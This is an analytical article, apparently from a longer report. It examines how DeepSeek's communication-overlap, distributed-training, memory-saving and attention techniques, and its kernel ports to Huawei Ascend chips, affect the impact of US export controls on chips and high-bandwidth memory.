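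| Chip | 8-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth needed (GB/s) | Fast links, one direction (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 322 | 200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 322 | 450 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 48 | 450 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 163 | 1,000 |

The H100 has enough NVLink bandwidth to hide communication behind computation at peak speed, but the H800, with its reduced NVLink, does not. Real kernels run below the peak, which lowers the bandwidth needed. Even so, at the 1,200 TFLOP/s that DeepGEMM reaches on large batches, an H800 needs about 195 gigabytes per second and NVLink delivers about 160, so the layer would take around 22% longer than its computation alone.

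However, the H100's advantage is mostly limited to communication within a server. InfiniBand's 50 gigabytes per second can hide communication only for a chip computing at up to about 300 TFLOP/s. That bandwidth is too low for either chip but just enough for the much slower H20. Once there is enough bandwidth to hide communication, more brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers not to keep adding it. The company also found that fused kernels use the arithmetic units, memory and network so heavily at once that chips may slow down to stay within their power limits.

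### How much of the gain is recovered performance

Perfect overlap would let an H800 train as fast as an equally well-programmed H100 but no faster. DeepSeek probably came close, since its reported speed per chip was similar to Nvidia's figure for the same design on H100s.

But most of the delay came from InfiniBand, which the export rules had not slowed, so only part of the gain made up for performance lost to the rules. A V3 token crosses InfiniBand up to four times and NVLink up to eight. At 50 gigabytes per second for InfiniBand and 160 for NVLink, the InfiniBand stage takes 1.6 times as long as the NVLink stage. By a rough calculation, if the stages ran one after the other, an H100 with the same InfiniBand network would cut total communication time by about 21% because its NVLink is faster.

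| | H800 | H100, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Communication | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Step time without overlap | 2.00 | 1.79 |
| Step time with perfect overlap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Speed-up from overlap | 2.00 | 1.79 |

On these assumptions, overlap doubles the H800's speed, but only a factor of 1.12 of that gain makes up for the restriction. An H100 owner could get the remaining factor of 1.79 from the same code. DeepEP's two-stage transfer removes the H800's disadvantage even without DualPipe, because NVLink forwards tokens faster than InfiniBand delivers them. The calculation leaves out tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek avoided but H100 owners can still use.

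Companies with unrestricted chips also use DeepSeek's code. Nebius, a cloud provider, says adding DeepEP to a training run of V3's design on 256 Nvidia B200s raised MFU by up to about 65%. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used training library, reports up to 41% faster pre-training of the same design on 256 of Nebius's B200s, from DeepEP and an 8-bit number format together. The two figures probably have different baselines, because both changes together should have gained more than DeepEP alone, but both figures suggest a large general gain.

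The newest American systems need this software less. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips with links that carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one exchange between experts during text generation would take about 7 microseconds on it, compared with about 120 over InfiniBand. A developer limited to H800s has to hide nearly all of the longer delay in software.

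### Training with infrequent synchronisation

Data parallelism causes a different type of traffic, because the groups of chips that hold copies of the model normally combine their corrections, called gradients, after every step. DeepSeek-V4 halves this traffic for its experts by rounding their gradients from 32 bits to 16 (BF16) before sending them. Each chip then uses FP32 to add up the gradients it receives, which avoids accumulating rounding errors. Even half the traffic is too much for a connection between distant data centres.

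DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced, reduces it much further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, explains the method and its successors. Each participating cluster, or learner, has a full copy of the model:

1. All learners start from the same weights.
2. Each learner trains on its own share of the text for H steps without contacting the others.
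3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the shared starting weights.
4. The system averages these differences and treats the result as a gradient, which a second, "outer" optimiser uses to update the shared weights.
5. Every learner loads the new shared weights and repeats the process.

If a weight starts at 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94, the average difference is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so it moves the weight further when the direction of change persists from one round to the next. This gives a much better model than simple averaging.

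Synchronising every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Sending one 2-byte correction for each of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters means transferring 1.34 terabytes. If each step took 20 seconds, two sites that synchronised at every step would need about 67 gigabytes per second in each direction. Synchronising every 100 steps would reduce the average to 0.67 gigabytes per second.

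DiLoCo still sends everything in one burst, during which the learners wait. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times, which lowers the peak bandwidth needed. Learners also keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the update a few steps late. Model quality changes little if the delay is short.

In both versions, a single slow or broken cluster can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by using a central program that collects fragments from whichever learners are ready and updates the shared weights once a minimum number have sent theirs. Learners that have processed more text count more heavily in the update. In Google's simulations, where each chip fails about once a year, using eight learners raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 80% on 2.4 million chips, but only from 88% to 98% on 150,000.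 Chinese developers with much smaller clusters would gain even less from this resilience.

*Covenant-72B* (2026), with 72 billion parameters, is one of the largest models trained with infrequent synchronisation. Volunteers, who could join and leave freely, trained it over ordinary internet connections using a related method that also compresses the updates heavily. Its developers call it "broadly competitive" with conventionally trained models of similar size. That is an achievement for training over home-grade networks, but DeepSeek-V3 has nine times as many parameters.

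The quality penalty seems modest, though there is little evidence. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on a language model, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. The percentages are its results converted to differences in loss.

| Training method | Perplexity, 2 nodes | Loss gap | Perplexity, 4 nodes | Loss gap |
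|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronising every step | 34.13 | – | 34.12 | – |
| DiLoCo, every 128 steps | 35.35 | +1.0% | 33.33 | −0.7% |
| DiLoCo, every 512 steps | 36.37 | +1.8% | 35.99 | +1.5% |

With four nodes, synchronising every 128 steps gave a better result than ordinary training, so random variation may account for much of the difference at that interval. The paper's own method, which compresses the updates, cut two-node traffic from DiLoCo's 94 gigabytes to 6.7 with almost the same perplexity, 35.48. Larger models may behave differently. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports benchmark results comparable to ordinary training for both dense and MoE models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tries to improve how the learners' updates are combined, using techniques designed to merge separately trained models without one interfering with another.

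Even a 1% penalty could matter. In Nvidia's comparison of 4-bit formats, one small model needed 36% more tokens to make up for a penalty of that size. If a developer needed the same increase after adding a second site of equal size, its physical compute would double, but its effective compute would rise to only about 1.5 times its original level.

DiLoCo is most useful to a company whose chips are spread across several sites, for example because it rents small amounts of computing from different data centres. It doesn't make individual chips faster, and each site still needs enough chips and fast links to train a full copy of the model, so it complements DeepEP and DualPipe but can't replace them. Because decoupled learners can run at different speeds, a company could in principle combine a site that has Nvidia chips with one that has Huawei chips. If the company rents the sites, it is unclear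 whether BIS would treat them as "linked data centers" when they exchange weights only once every few hundred steps.

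## Saving memory when high-bandwidth memory is restricted

Hiding communication keeps a chip busy only if its HBM can hold the data it needs and deliver it quickly enough. Capacity, in gigabytes, determines whether a model fits, and bandwidth, in terabytes per second, determines how quickly the chip can read it. DeepSeek's H800s had the same 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second as the H100, so the early export rules did not put the company at a disadvantage on memory. The December 2024 control on HBM affects companies that build their own accelerators. If Huawei can't get enough HBM, it has to put less in each chip, use slower memory or make fewer chips.

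### The memory budget for training

A common training setup uses the Adam optimiser, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. It needs 16 bytes per parameter, while DeepSeek-V3 needed slightly less:

| Stored for each parameter | Common setup | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weight | 2 bytes | 1 (FP8) or 2 (BF16) |
| Gradient | 2 | 4 |
| Master copy of the weight | 4 | 4 |
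| Two running averages | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 13 or 14 |

The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter would take 25.6 terabytes of memory, not counting activations. That would fill 400 devices with 64 gigabytes each, or 200 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. V4 needed less than this because its optimiser, Muon, keeps only one running average for most parameters.

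But 400 devices would be far too few to train V4 in a few months anyway. V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of six. At the 385 TFLOP/s per chip that V3's cluster reached, 400 chips would need about two years. A cluster that can finish in a few months has several times as much memory as the budget requires. V3's 2,048 H800s had 164 terabytes of HBM in total, and one full set of weights, gradients and running averages took up only about 9 terabytes.

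Memory still runs short because chips often hold duplicates of the same data and activations can take up more space than everything in the table.

### Savings and their costs

Under plain data parallelism, every group of chips stores the same master weights and running averages. V3 used ZeRO-1, a method that gives each group only a share of them. Each group updates its share and sends the new weights to the others. With N groups and the 16-byte budget, each group stores:

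bytes per parameter = 4 + 12 / N

With eight groups, each needs 5.5 bytes per parameter instead of 16. This adds almost no network traffic, because the groups already have to combine their gradients after every step. More aggressive versions also split the gradients and working weights, but chips must then fetch weights over the network before computing each layer.

V3's layout already spread the experts across 1,024 chips, using 16 pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism. DualPipe kept two copies of the parameters on those chips, so each chip held about 1.3 billion expert parameters. At 12 bytes per parameter, not counting the working weights, that is about 15 gigabytes per chip before ZeRO-1 divides any of it. Storing the running averages in 16 bits instead of 32 saved 2.7 terabytes per copy of the model, and DeepSeek observed no loss of quality.

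Reducing the memory used by activations took more work. The backward pass needs many of the values from the forward pass, and a chip can either store them or recompute them. Recomputing the whole forward pass increases the arithmetic by a third, from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek recomputed only values that take little compute to restore. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, these were the outputs of the normalisation layers, the expanded keys and values in attention, and the outputs of SwiGLU in the experts.

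In each MoE layer, a token passes through nine experts. Each expert computes two lists of 2,048 numbers, which SwiGLU combines into a third. Storing all three lists at 16 bits per number would take 111 kilobytes per token in each layer, counting all nine experts. DeepSeek stored only the first two lists, at 8 bits per number, which takes 37 kilobytes. With DualPipe, each chip holds activations for up to 17 micro-batches, from about four layers for each micro-batch. If a micro-batch is one sequence of 4,096 tokens, this saves about 20 of the H800's 80 gigabytes of memory.

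Standard training software either stores or recomputes the output of a whole module at a time. V4 needed finer control because each of its layers passes on four parallel streams of values instead of one. For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that lets developers mark individual values for recomputation. It finds the smallest set of operations that can rebuild each value and frees that value's memory until the backward pass needs the value again.

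Developers can also move data to host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor. DeepSeek did this with a running average of V3's weights, which it used to estimate how well the model would perform after the learning rate fell. The server updated this average in the background after each step, so storing and updating it used no HBM and added no training time.

Moving the master weights and Adam's averages to host memory would save far more. It would take 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter out of HBM, so a 1.6-trillion-parameter model would fit on 100 devices of 64 gigabytes instead of 400, not counting activations. Each device would have to move about 192 gigabytes in and out at every step, which takes 3 seconds each way at 64 gigabytes per second. With V4's largest batch of 94 million tokens, a step on so small a cluster would last about 12 minutes, so the delay would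 hardly matter. But the chips in a server share the host's memory bandwidth, which could slow the transfers, and with small batches the transfers would take up a larger share of each step. An eight-device server would also need about 1.5 terabytes of host memory.

DeepSeek says its memory savings let it train V3 without tensor parallelism, a technique that saves memory but adds traffic within every layer. If V3's layers had been split over the eight chips in a server, with two exchanges per layer in each direction, each chip would have sent about 6 megabytes per token. At the 160 gigabytes per second that the H800's NVLink delivered, this would have added about 47% to the computing time if communication had not overlapped with computation. On an H100, which has faster NVLink, it would have added about 21%. Saving memory therefore recovered some of the performance that DeepSeek had lost to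 slower links, even though the export rules had not restricted the H800's memory.

### Why generating text needs bandwidth

Pre-training reuses each weight for thousands of tokens, but a model generates text one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a shift from multiplying matrices by matrices to multiplying matrices by vectors, which requires much more memory traffic per operation. An H800 can do about 295 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Processing a single token takes two operations for each two-byte weight, or one per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

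When a chip generates several hundred answers together, it can use each weight it reads for all of them, which spreads out the time spent reading weights. But each answer has its own KV cache, which the chip must read separately. Reading Llama 3.1 405B's 52-gigabyte cache for 100,000 tokens takes an H800 about 15 milliseconds for each new token, and two such caches wouldn't fit on the chip. A large cache therefore slows each answer and limits how many the chip can generate together.

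This matters for training because post-training now consists largely of generating text. For V4, DeepSeek first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding using reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many practice answers. It then had the final model write its own answers and learn to match the predictions of more than ten specialists, a method called on-policy distillation. Laboratories also use models to write training text.

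Distillation also creates a memory problem, because a specialist's full prediction for one token is a list of about 128,000 numbers, one for each entry in the vocabulary. DeepSeek instead stored the 7,168 numbers from the specialist's last layer, about 18 times fewer, and recomputed the prediction from them when needed. It also kept the specialists' weights in central storage and loaded them on demand.

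### Multi-head latent attention

Attention runs in parallel in many "heads", each with its own keys and values. V3 has 128 heads, so caching a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each would mean storing 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Most models reduce this with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 heads but only eight sets, so it stores 2,048 numbers per token in every layer.

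V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with an earlier model:

1. The model compresses the information for all 128 heads into one latent vector of 512 numbers.
2. It stores this vector in the cache with 64 more numbers that encode the token's position.
3. Two learned matrices expand the vector into separate keys and values for each head. When generating text, the software can fold these matrices into neighbouring calculations, so the chip never has to write out the full keys and values.

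The total is 576 numbers per token in each layer, 57 times fewer than for separate keys and values. At 16 bits per number and over 61 layers, that comes to the 70 kilobytes per token that DeepSeek's engineers reported. The model learns the compression during training, so a developer can't get the same result just by installing a new kernel.

### Compressed attention in DeepSeek-V4

MLA shrinks each entry in the cache but still stores one for every token. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, using two types of attention in alternating layers:

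- Compressed sparse attention stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a learned weighted sum over eight tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer scores the entries, and attention reads only the best 1,024.
- Heavily compressed attention stores one entry for every 128 tokens and reads all of them.

At one million tokens, a layer of the first type has 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a layer of the second type has about 7,800 entries. Both types also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

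DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens, the larger V4 needs 27% of the FLOP per token and 10% of the KV cache of V3.2, V3's successor. The smaller V4 needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. These savings depend on very long texts. At short lengths, attention is a small share of the computation, and the larger V4 needs more arithmetic than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. V4 scored better than V3.2 on most benchmarks, but it was trained on different data with a different optimiser, so the scores don't show whether the compression reduced its quality.

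DeepSeek cut memory use further in September 2026 with the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Only four of its 40 layers create entries for the long-range cache, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token, or 2.5 entries per token in total. At about 4 bits per number, each entry takes 356 bytes including its index key, so the long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss of quality from the 4-bit storage.

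| Model | KV cache per token | At 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 KB | 52 GB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 328 KB | 33 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger version | About 5 KB | 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.9 KB | 0.09 GB |

The V4 figure is calculated from the size and number of its cache entries. The first three rows assume 16-bit storage, so switching to 8 bits would roughly halve those figures. The table leaves out the uncompressed cache for the most recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the length of the text.

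DeepSeek keeps part of the cache outside HBM. When it serves V4.1-Flash, it stores the long-range cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours. If a later request starts with the same text, the system loads the cache instead of processing the text again. DeepSeek keeps the cache for recent tokens in a pool made from 10% of each server's ordinary memory. If that data is missing, the system reprocesses only the last 128 tokens to restore it approximately.

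### Lookup tables outside HBM

The experts in an MoE model are hard to move out of HBM, because the router picks them only when a token reaches their layer. The chip would have to wait while the weights arrived. Engram, a component that DeepSeek developed with Peking University, avoids this by storing some of the model's knowledge in lookup tables. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works:

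1. The software takes the last two or three tokens and uses a hash function, a fixed formula, to turn them into row numbers.
2. It fetches those rows from large tables of learned numbers.
3. The model compares the rows with what it has worked out so far from the context. If they don't fit, it gives them little weight.
4. It adds the result to the token's values and continues with attention.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can determine them before the model runs. It can then fetch the rows from host memory while the chip computes earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues report that putting a table with 100 billion parameters in host memory slowed the model by less than 3%.

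They also tested how well tables can replace experts by moving some of the inactive parameters from experts to tables, while keeping the total number of parameters and the arithmetic per token constant. Moving 20% to 25% worked best, lowering the loss of a 10-billion-parameter model from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Even with about 60% in tables, the model did about as well as one with only experts. By that measure, roughly half of the model's parameters could sit in host memory without making it worse. A 27-billion-parameter version also beat an equally large MoE model on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

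These models were small, but DeepSeek has since put 196 billion Engram parameters into V4.1-Flash, alongside 552 billion others. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) measured two tables of about that size in the host memory of a server with four H200s. They took up 190 gibibytes (about 204 gigabytes), equal to more than a third of the four chips' combined HBM. Fetching rows took less than 1% of the time to generate each token.

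Engram saves no HBM during pre-training. Both DeepSeek papers describe splitting the tables across the accelerators, because the tables keep changing during training and also need gradients and optimiser states. To reduce memory use, DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash's tables with an optimiser that keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. It also left the tables in accelerator memory while the model generated practice answers for reinforcement learning, because host memory was already under pressure at that stage. So far, the HBM savings mainly benefit companies serving a finished model.

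Other researchers are trying to make the tables cheaper to store. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes a pool of memory shared by several servers. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that this pool performs almost as well as local memory. It also describes a design that matches Engram's loss with 20% to 27% fewer table parameters, and another that keeps some of the data on solid-state drives. It cites evidence that lookup tables help with some scientific questions and make the model worse at others.

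### The H20 as a chip for generation

The H20's memory bandwidth, 19% higher than the H100's, can make up for its slow arithmetic when a model generates text. Its memory capacity also helps, because a server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes, enough for DeepSeek-V3's 671 gigabytes of 8-bit weights and some KV cache. A server with eight H800s has only 640 gigabytes, so the same model needs more than one.

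The H20's advantage depends on the type of attention, though. In Llama's attention, the chip does about 16 operations for every byte of cache. In V3's, all 128 heads use the same latent vector, so the chip does about 242 operations per byte. The H20 can do only 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. The table shows how long attention would take for one new token after 100,000 tokens of context, if a single chip did all the work in 16 bits at its peak speed. Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the longer of the two times determines how long attention takes.

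| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B: reading the cache | 15.4 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Llama 3.1 405B: arithmetic | 0.8 ms | 5.6 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3: reading the cache | 2.1 ms | 1.8 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3: arithmetic | 1.7 ms | 11.5 ms |

By this estimate, the H20 is about 1.2 times as fast as the H100 for Llama's attention but more than five times slower for V3's. MLA saves memory bandwidth by making the chip do more arithmetic, and the H20 is slow at arithmetic. Attention on an H20 still takes less time for V3 than for Llama. At short context lengths, reading the weights matters more, and the H20 regains its advantage. V4's attention reads far fewer entries, which also reduces the arithmetic, so it should suit the H20 better than V3's.

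### Chinese production of HBM

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have to find their own HBM, but China still produced very little of it in late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is the closest to making a domestic replacement. It has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, to several Chinese chip designers. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, CXMT was due to start limited production within two months of late October. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to make 2.8 times as many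 chips as SK Hynix for each usable one. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon are among the companies testing CXMT's HBM3E memory. They could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* cites estimates that CXMT is three to five years behind the leaders, and quotes an analyst who calls its HBM "unproven at scale."

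Earlier reports of Chinese HBM production were too optimistic, or at least hard to confirm. In 2024, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, from Tom's Hardware, relayed a claim that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2, an older generation. But two years later, the same outlet found that nobody in China made HBM in volume.

CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is one finished 24-gigabyte stack, the plant could supply enough memory for 5,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators a month, at 144 gigabytes each. Over a year, that would be 60,000 accelerators with a combined TPP equal to about 30,000 H100s. This would be enough for many clusters the size of DeepSeek's V3 system if the plant ran at full capacity and every stack worked.

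Huawei has another source of HBM but hasn't identified it. In 2025 it said it would offer two types of its own HBM, and in March 2026 it launched the Atlas 350, a card built on its Ascend 950PR chip with 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei has no memory factory, and Tom's Hardware found no named manufacturer. Another Chinese company, XMC, has been building an HBM production line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output from it.

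The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can make. The Standard reports that Chinese makers of AI chips have struggled to get enough advanced memory to increase output, and that some buy it through unofficial channels for several times the usual price. Huawei and three other companies raised their chip prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to expand production. But these reports don't say how many more chips Huawei could have made with enough memory. HBM is scarce worldwide, so the export control isn't the only reason for the higher prices. SK Hynix told investors that some customers were choosing shorter HBM stacks because demand exceeded supply.

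### How far software can replace HBM

Most of these techniques move data from HBM to kinds of memory that China can make. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, and the Chinese company YMTC ranks third in shipments of the flash memory used in solid-state drives. The HBM control covers neither product. A Chinese company can therefore put optimiser states, lookup tables and old KV caches on hardware that the United States can't easily withhold.

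If each chip needed less memory, Huawei could also build more chips. The HBM in seven Ascend 950DTs, which have 144 gigabytes each, would be enough for nine 950PRs, which have 112, if the two chips could use the same type of memory. Some chips that only run trained models use LPDDR5X instead of HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR5X, which is common in phones. But fewer or slower HBM stacks provide less bandwidth, and training chips such as Huawei's Ascend series still need HBM.

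The effect on the export control therefore depends on what the chips are used for. When a model generates text, a smaller cache lets the same chip work on more answers at once. With 40 gigabytes free for caches and 100,000 tokens of context per answer, a chip has room for about five answers from V3 or 80 from the larger V4. The chip won't generate text 16 times as fast with V4, because reading weights and doing arithmetic also take time, but the gain for reinforcement learning could be large. Pre-training mainly needs arithmetic. If a shortage of HBM leaves Huawei with half as many finished accelerators, its customers can do half as much arithmetic, and saving memory on the remaining chips won't make up for the loss.

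Rivals with unrestricted chips can use nearly all of these savings too. DeepSeek published its designs for latent attention, compressed attention and Engram. Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, can already keep Engram's tables in host memory. American laboratories also want smaller caches. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that the memory needs of language models grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory such as HBM usually grows by less than 50%.

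## Moving open kernels to Huawei and AMD chips

Saving memory helps Huawei's customers only if their software runs well on Huawei's chips, and most published kernels run only on Nvidia's. For example, DeepSeek said in 2025 that DeepGEMM required an Nvidia Hopper or Blackwell chip and a recent version of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, and AMD's is ROCm.

Porting a kernel, which means rewriting it for another platform, can't make a chip faster than its hardware allows. For a Chinese developer, a port to Huawei's Ascend chips recovers performance lost by giving up Nvidia's mature software. American laboratories don't use Ascend chips, so they gain little from such a port.

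### Why CUDA code doesn't simply recompile

A CUDA program describes what one thread does, and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. Each of an H800's 132 processors has tensor cores, general-purpose CUDA cores and a small, fast memory that its threads share. When one group of threads waits for data, the hardware switches to another.

Yu (2026) explains in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* that Huawei's Ascend chips work differently. Each core combines a cube unit, which multiplies matrices, with a vector unit, which does simpler operations on lists of numbers. A separate engine moves data between memory and the chip. These units run independently, so the code must give each one its own instructions and make it wait for the others when necessary.

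The code also has to manage the buffers that feed the cube unit. On the Ascend 910B, the two input buffers hold 64 kilobytes each and the output buffer holds 128. A tile of 128×128 16-bit numbers takes 32 kilobytes, so each input buffer can hold one tile in use while the next one loads. The running totals for a tile that size take 64 kilobytes in FP32. A 256×256 tile would reuse each number more often, but its totals would need 256 kilobytes and wouldn't fit in the output buffer.

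An Ascend kernel usually comes with a second program that runs on the server's main processor. This program divides the matrices into tiles, assigns them to cores and passes the plan to the kernel. CUDA software makes similar choices, but for Nvidia's hardware. For example, DeepGEMM's 112-column blocks keep more of an H800's 132 processors busy, but don't have this benefit on a chip with a different number of cores.

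Even code for older Ascend chips may need rewriting for the 950. Earlier generations applied each instruction to a whole list of numbers. The 950 can also run groups of threads that take different paths through a program, as Nvidia's chips do. This should make irregular code easier to port, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* suggests the need for a major software redesign may be slowing adoption.

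### One expert multiplication on both chips

In DeepSeek-V3, an expert first turns each token's 7,168 numbers into two lists of 2,048. If the router sends the expert 256 tokens, the kernel multiplies a 256×7,168 matrix by a 7,168×4,096 matrix. The result divides into 64 tiles of 128×128, each the sum of 56 smaller matrix products. The table compares how the two kinds of chip perform this multiplication in BF16.

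| Step | Nvidia H800 | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | Software picks tile sizes and compiles a kernel for them | A host program plans tiles, buffers and cores, then passes the plan to the kernel |
| Fetch the data | A copy unit loads tiles into shared memory | The transfer engine moves tiles through two levels of buffers, arranged in small blocks |
| Multiply | Tensor cores keep the totals in registers | The cube unit keeps the totals in its own output buffer |
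| Apply SwiGLU | CUDA cores on the same processor can read the totals directly | The vector unit needs the totals in a different buffer |
| Coordinate | Threads wait at barriers while others continue | The code sets signals between the units |

Hopper also applies FP8 scales on its CUDA cores, while the Ascend 950, like Blackwell, has instructions that load and multiply numbers along with their block scales. A line-by-line translation of the Hopper kernel would leave those instructions unused, so a good port keeps the original's inputs and outputs but replaces most of the code in between.

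### DeepSeek's release of September 2026

DeepSeek published ports of its open kernels to Huawei's Ascend chips on 30 September 2026. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices in BF16, FP8 and FP4, and DeepEP-Ascend handles communication for mixture-of-experts models. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, Huawei supported the work, and the two companies tuned computation and communication on a supernode with 128 Ascend 950s.

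DeepGEMM-Ascend keeps the Python package name and interface of the Nvidia version, and DeepEP-Ascend closely follows the interface of its Nvidia counterpart. A training program can therefore request an expert multiplication the same way on either chip, and the library handles Ascend's instructions and data layout. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to its existing libraries for attention, vector operations and selecting the highest-scoring entries, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 开源面向华为昇腾算力平台的基础设施组件，与英伟达平台一一对应*.

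The ports seem fast, at least in DeepSeek's own tests. Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports the company's claim that BF16 multiplication on the Ascend 950DT reached 99.8% of the theoretical peak under some conditions. DeepGEMM's best published result on an H800 was 78% of peak, though in FP8. The Ascend figure probably comes from large, regular matrices, and a whole training step would run well below it.

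Few developers can check these results. DeepSeek ran its benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that isn't publicly available, according to TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* (2026). Both new libraries require an Ascend 950, so owners of the older 910C can't use them. DeepGEMM-Ascend also needs CANN 9.20, and DeepEP-Ascend needs chips with a Huawei connection feature called UBMEM.

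### What TileLang automates

The same release added native Ascend 950 support to TileLang, a Python-based language for writing kernels. A team at Peking University developed it, and it has been open source since January 2025. An adapter for earlier Ascend chips appeared that September. In TileLang, a programmer could describe the expert multiplication like this:

1. Reserve on-chip space for a tile of token values, a tile of weights and a tile of totals.
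2. Copy in the next two input tiles.
3. Multiply them and add the result to the totals.
4. Repeat for all 56 pairs, copying the next pair during each multiplication.
5. Write the totals to memory.

The compiler turns these steps into instructions for a particular chip. For the Ascend 950, it schedules the work and inserts the waits between units, which programmers would otherwise do by hand. It builds on Ascend C, Huawei's lower-level kernel language. OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언*, an opinion column, says TileLang cut one attention kernel from over 500 lines to 80.

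Shorter code is easier to port, but it won't necessarily run fast on every chip. The programmer still chooses the algorithm and often the tile size, and a tile that suits an H800 may be too large for Ascend's buffers. DeepSeek claims that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a high-performance counterpart on Ascend. It is unclear from this claim how much each kernel had to change.

ITHome reports that most of the kernels DeepSeek used to train V4 are written in TileLang. DeepSeek can therefore move much of its training code to Ascend without starting again from CUDA. TileLang also supports AMD's ROCm and Apple's Metal, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026), so its benefits aren't limited to Chinese chips.

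### Huawei opens CANN

DeepSeek's Ascend tools all depend on CANN, which includes a compiler, a library of ready-made operations and software for communication between chips. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) announced a steering committee for CANN and a commitment to full open-source development. GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported in February that Huawei had finished making CANN open source. In August, Huawei also presented the open-source release of AscendNPU IR, a foundation of its compiler, and of an Ascend version of Triton, another kernel language (Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend*, 2026).

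Open code lets outside engineers trace and fix faults instead of waiting for Huawei, but there may not be many who do so. Huawei claimed 4 million Ascend developers in February. A later company figure, reported in Dünya's *DeepSeek ve Huawei Nvidia’ya karşı birleşti*, was about 5,200 monthly active CANN developers. The figures count different things, but the smaller is probably a better guide to how many people regularly work on CANN.

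### Serving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascend

The best evidence that DeepSeek's ports work at scale is DeepInfer, the software that runs the company's models for its users. DeepSeek first published it in October 2026 with benchmarks for Nvidia chips only, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer*. On 1 December it released the production code for Huawei's Ascend chips. That code was already serving V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users.

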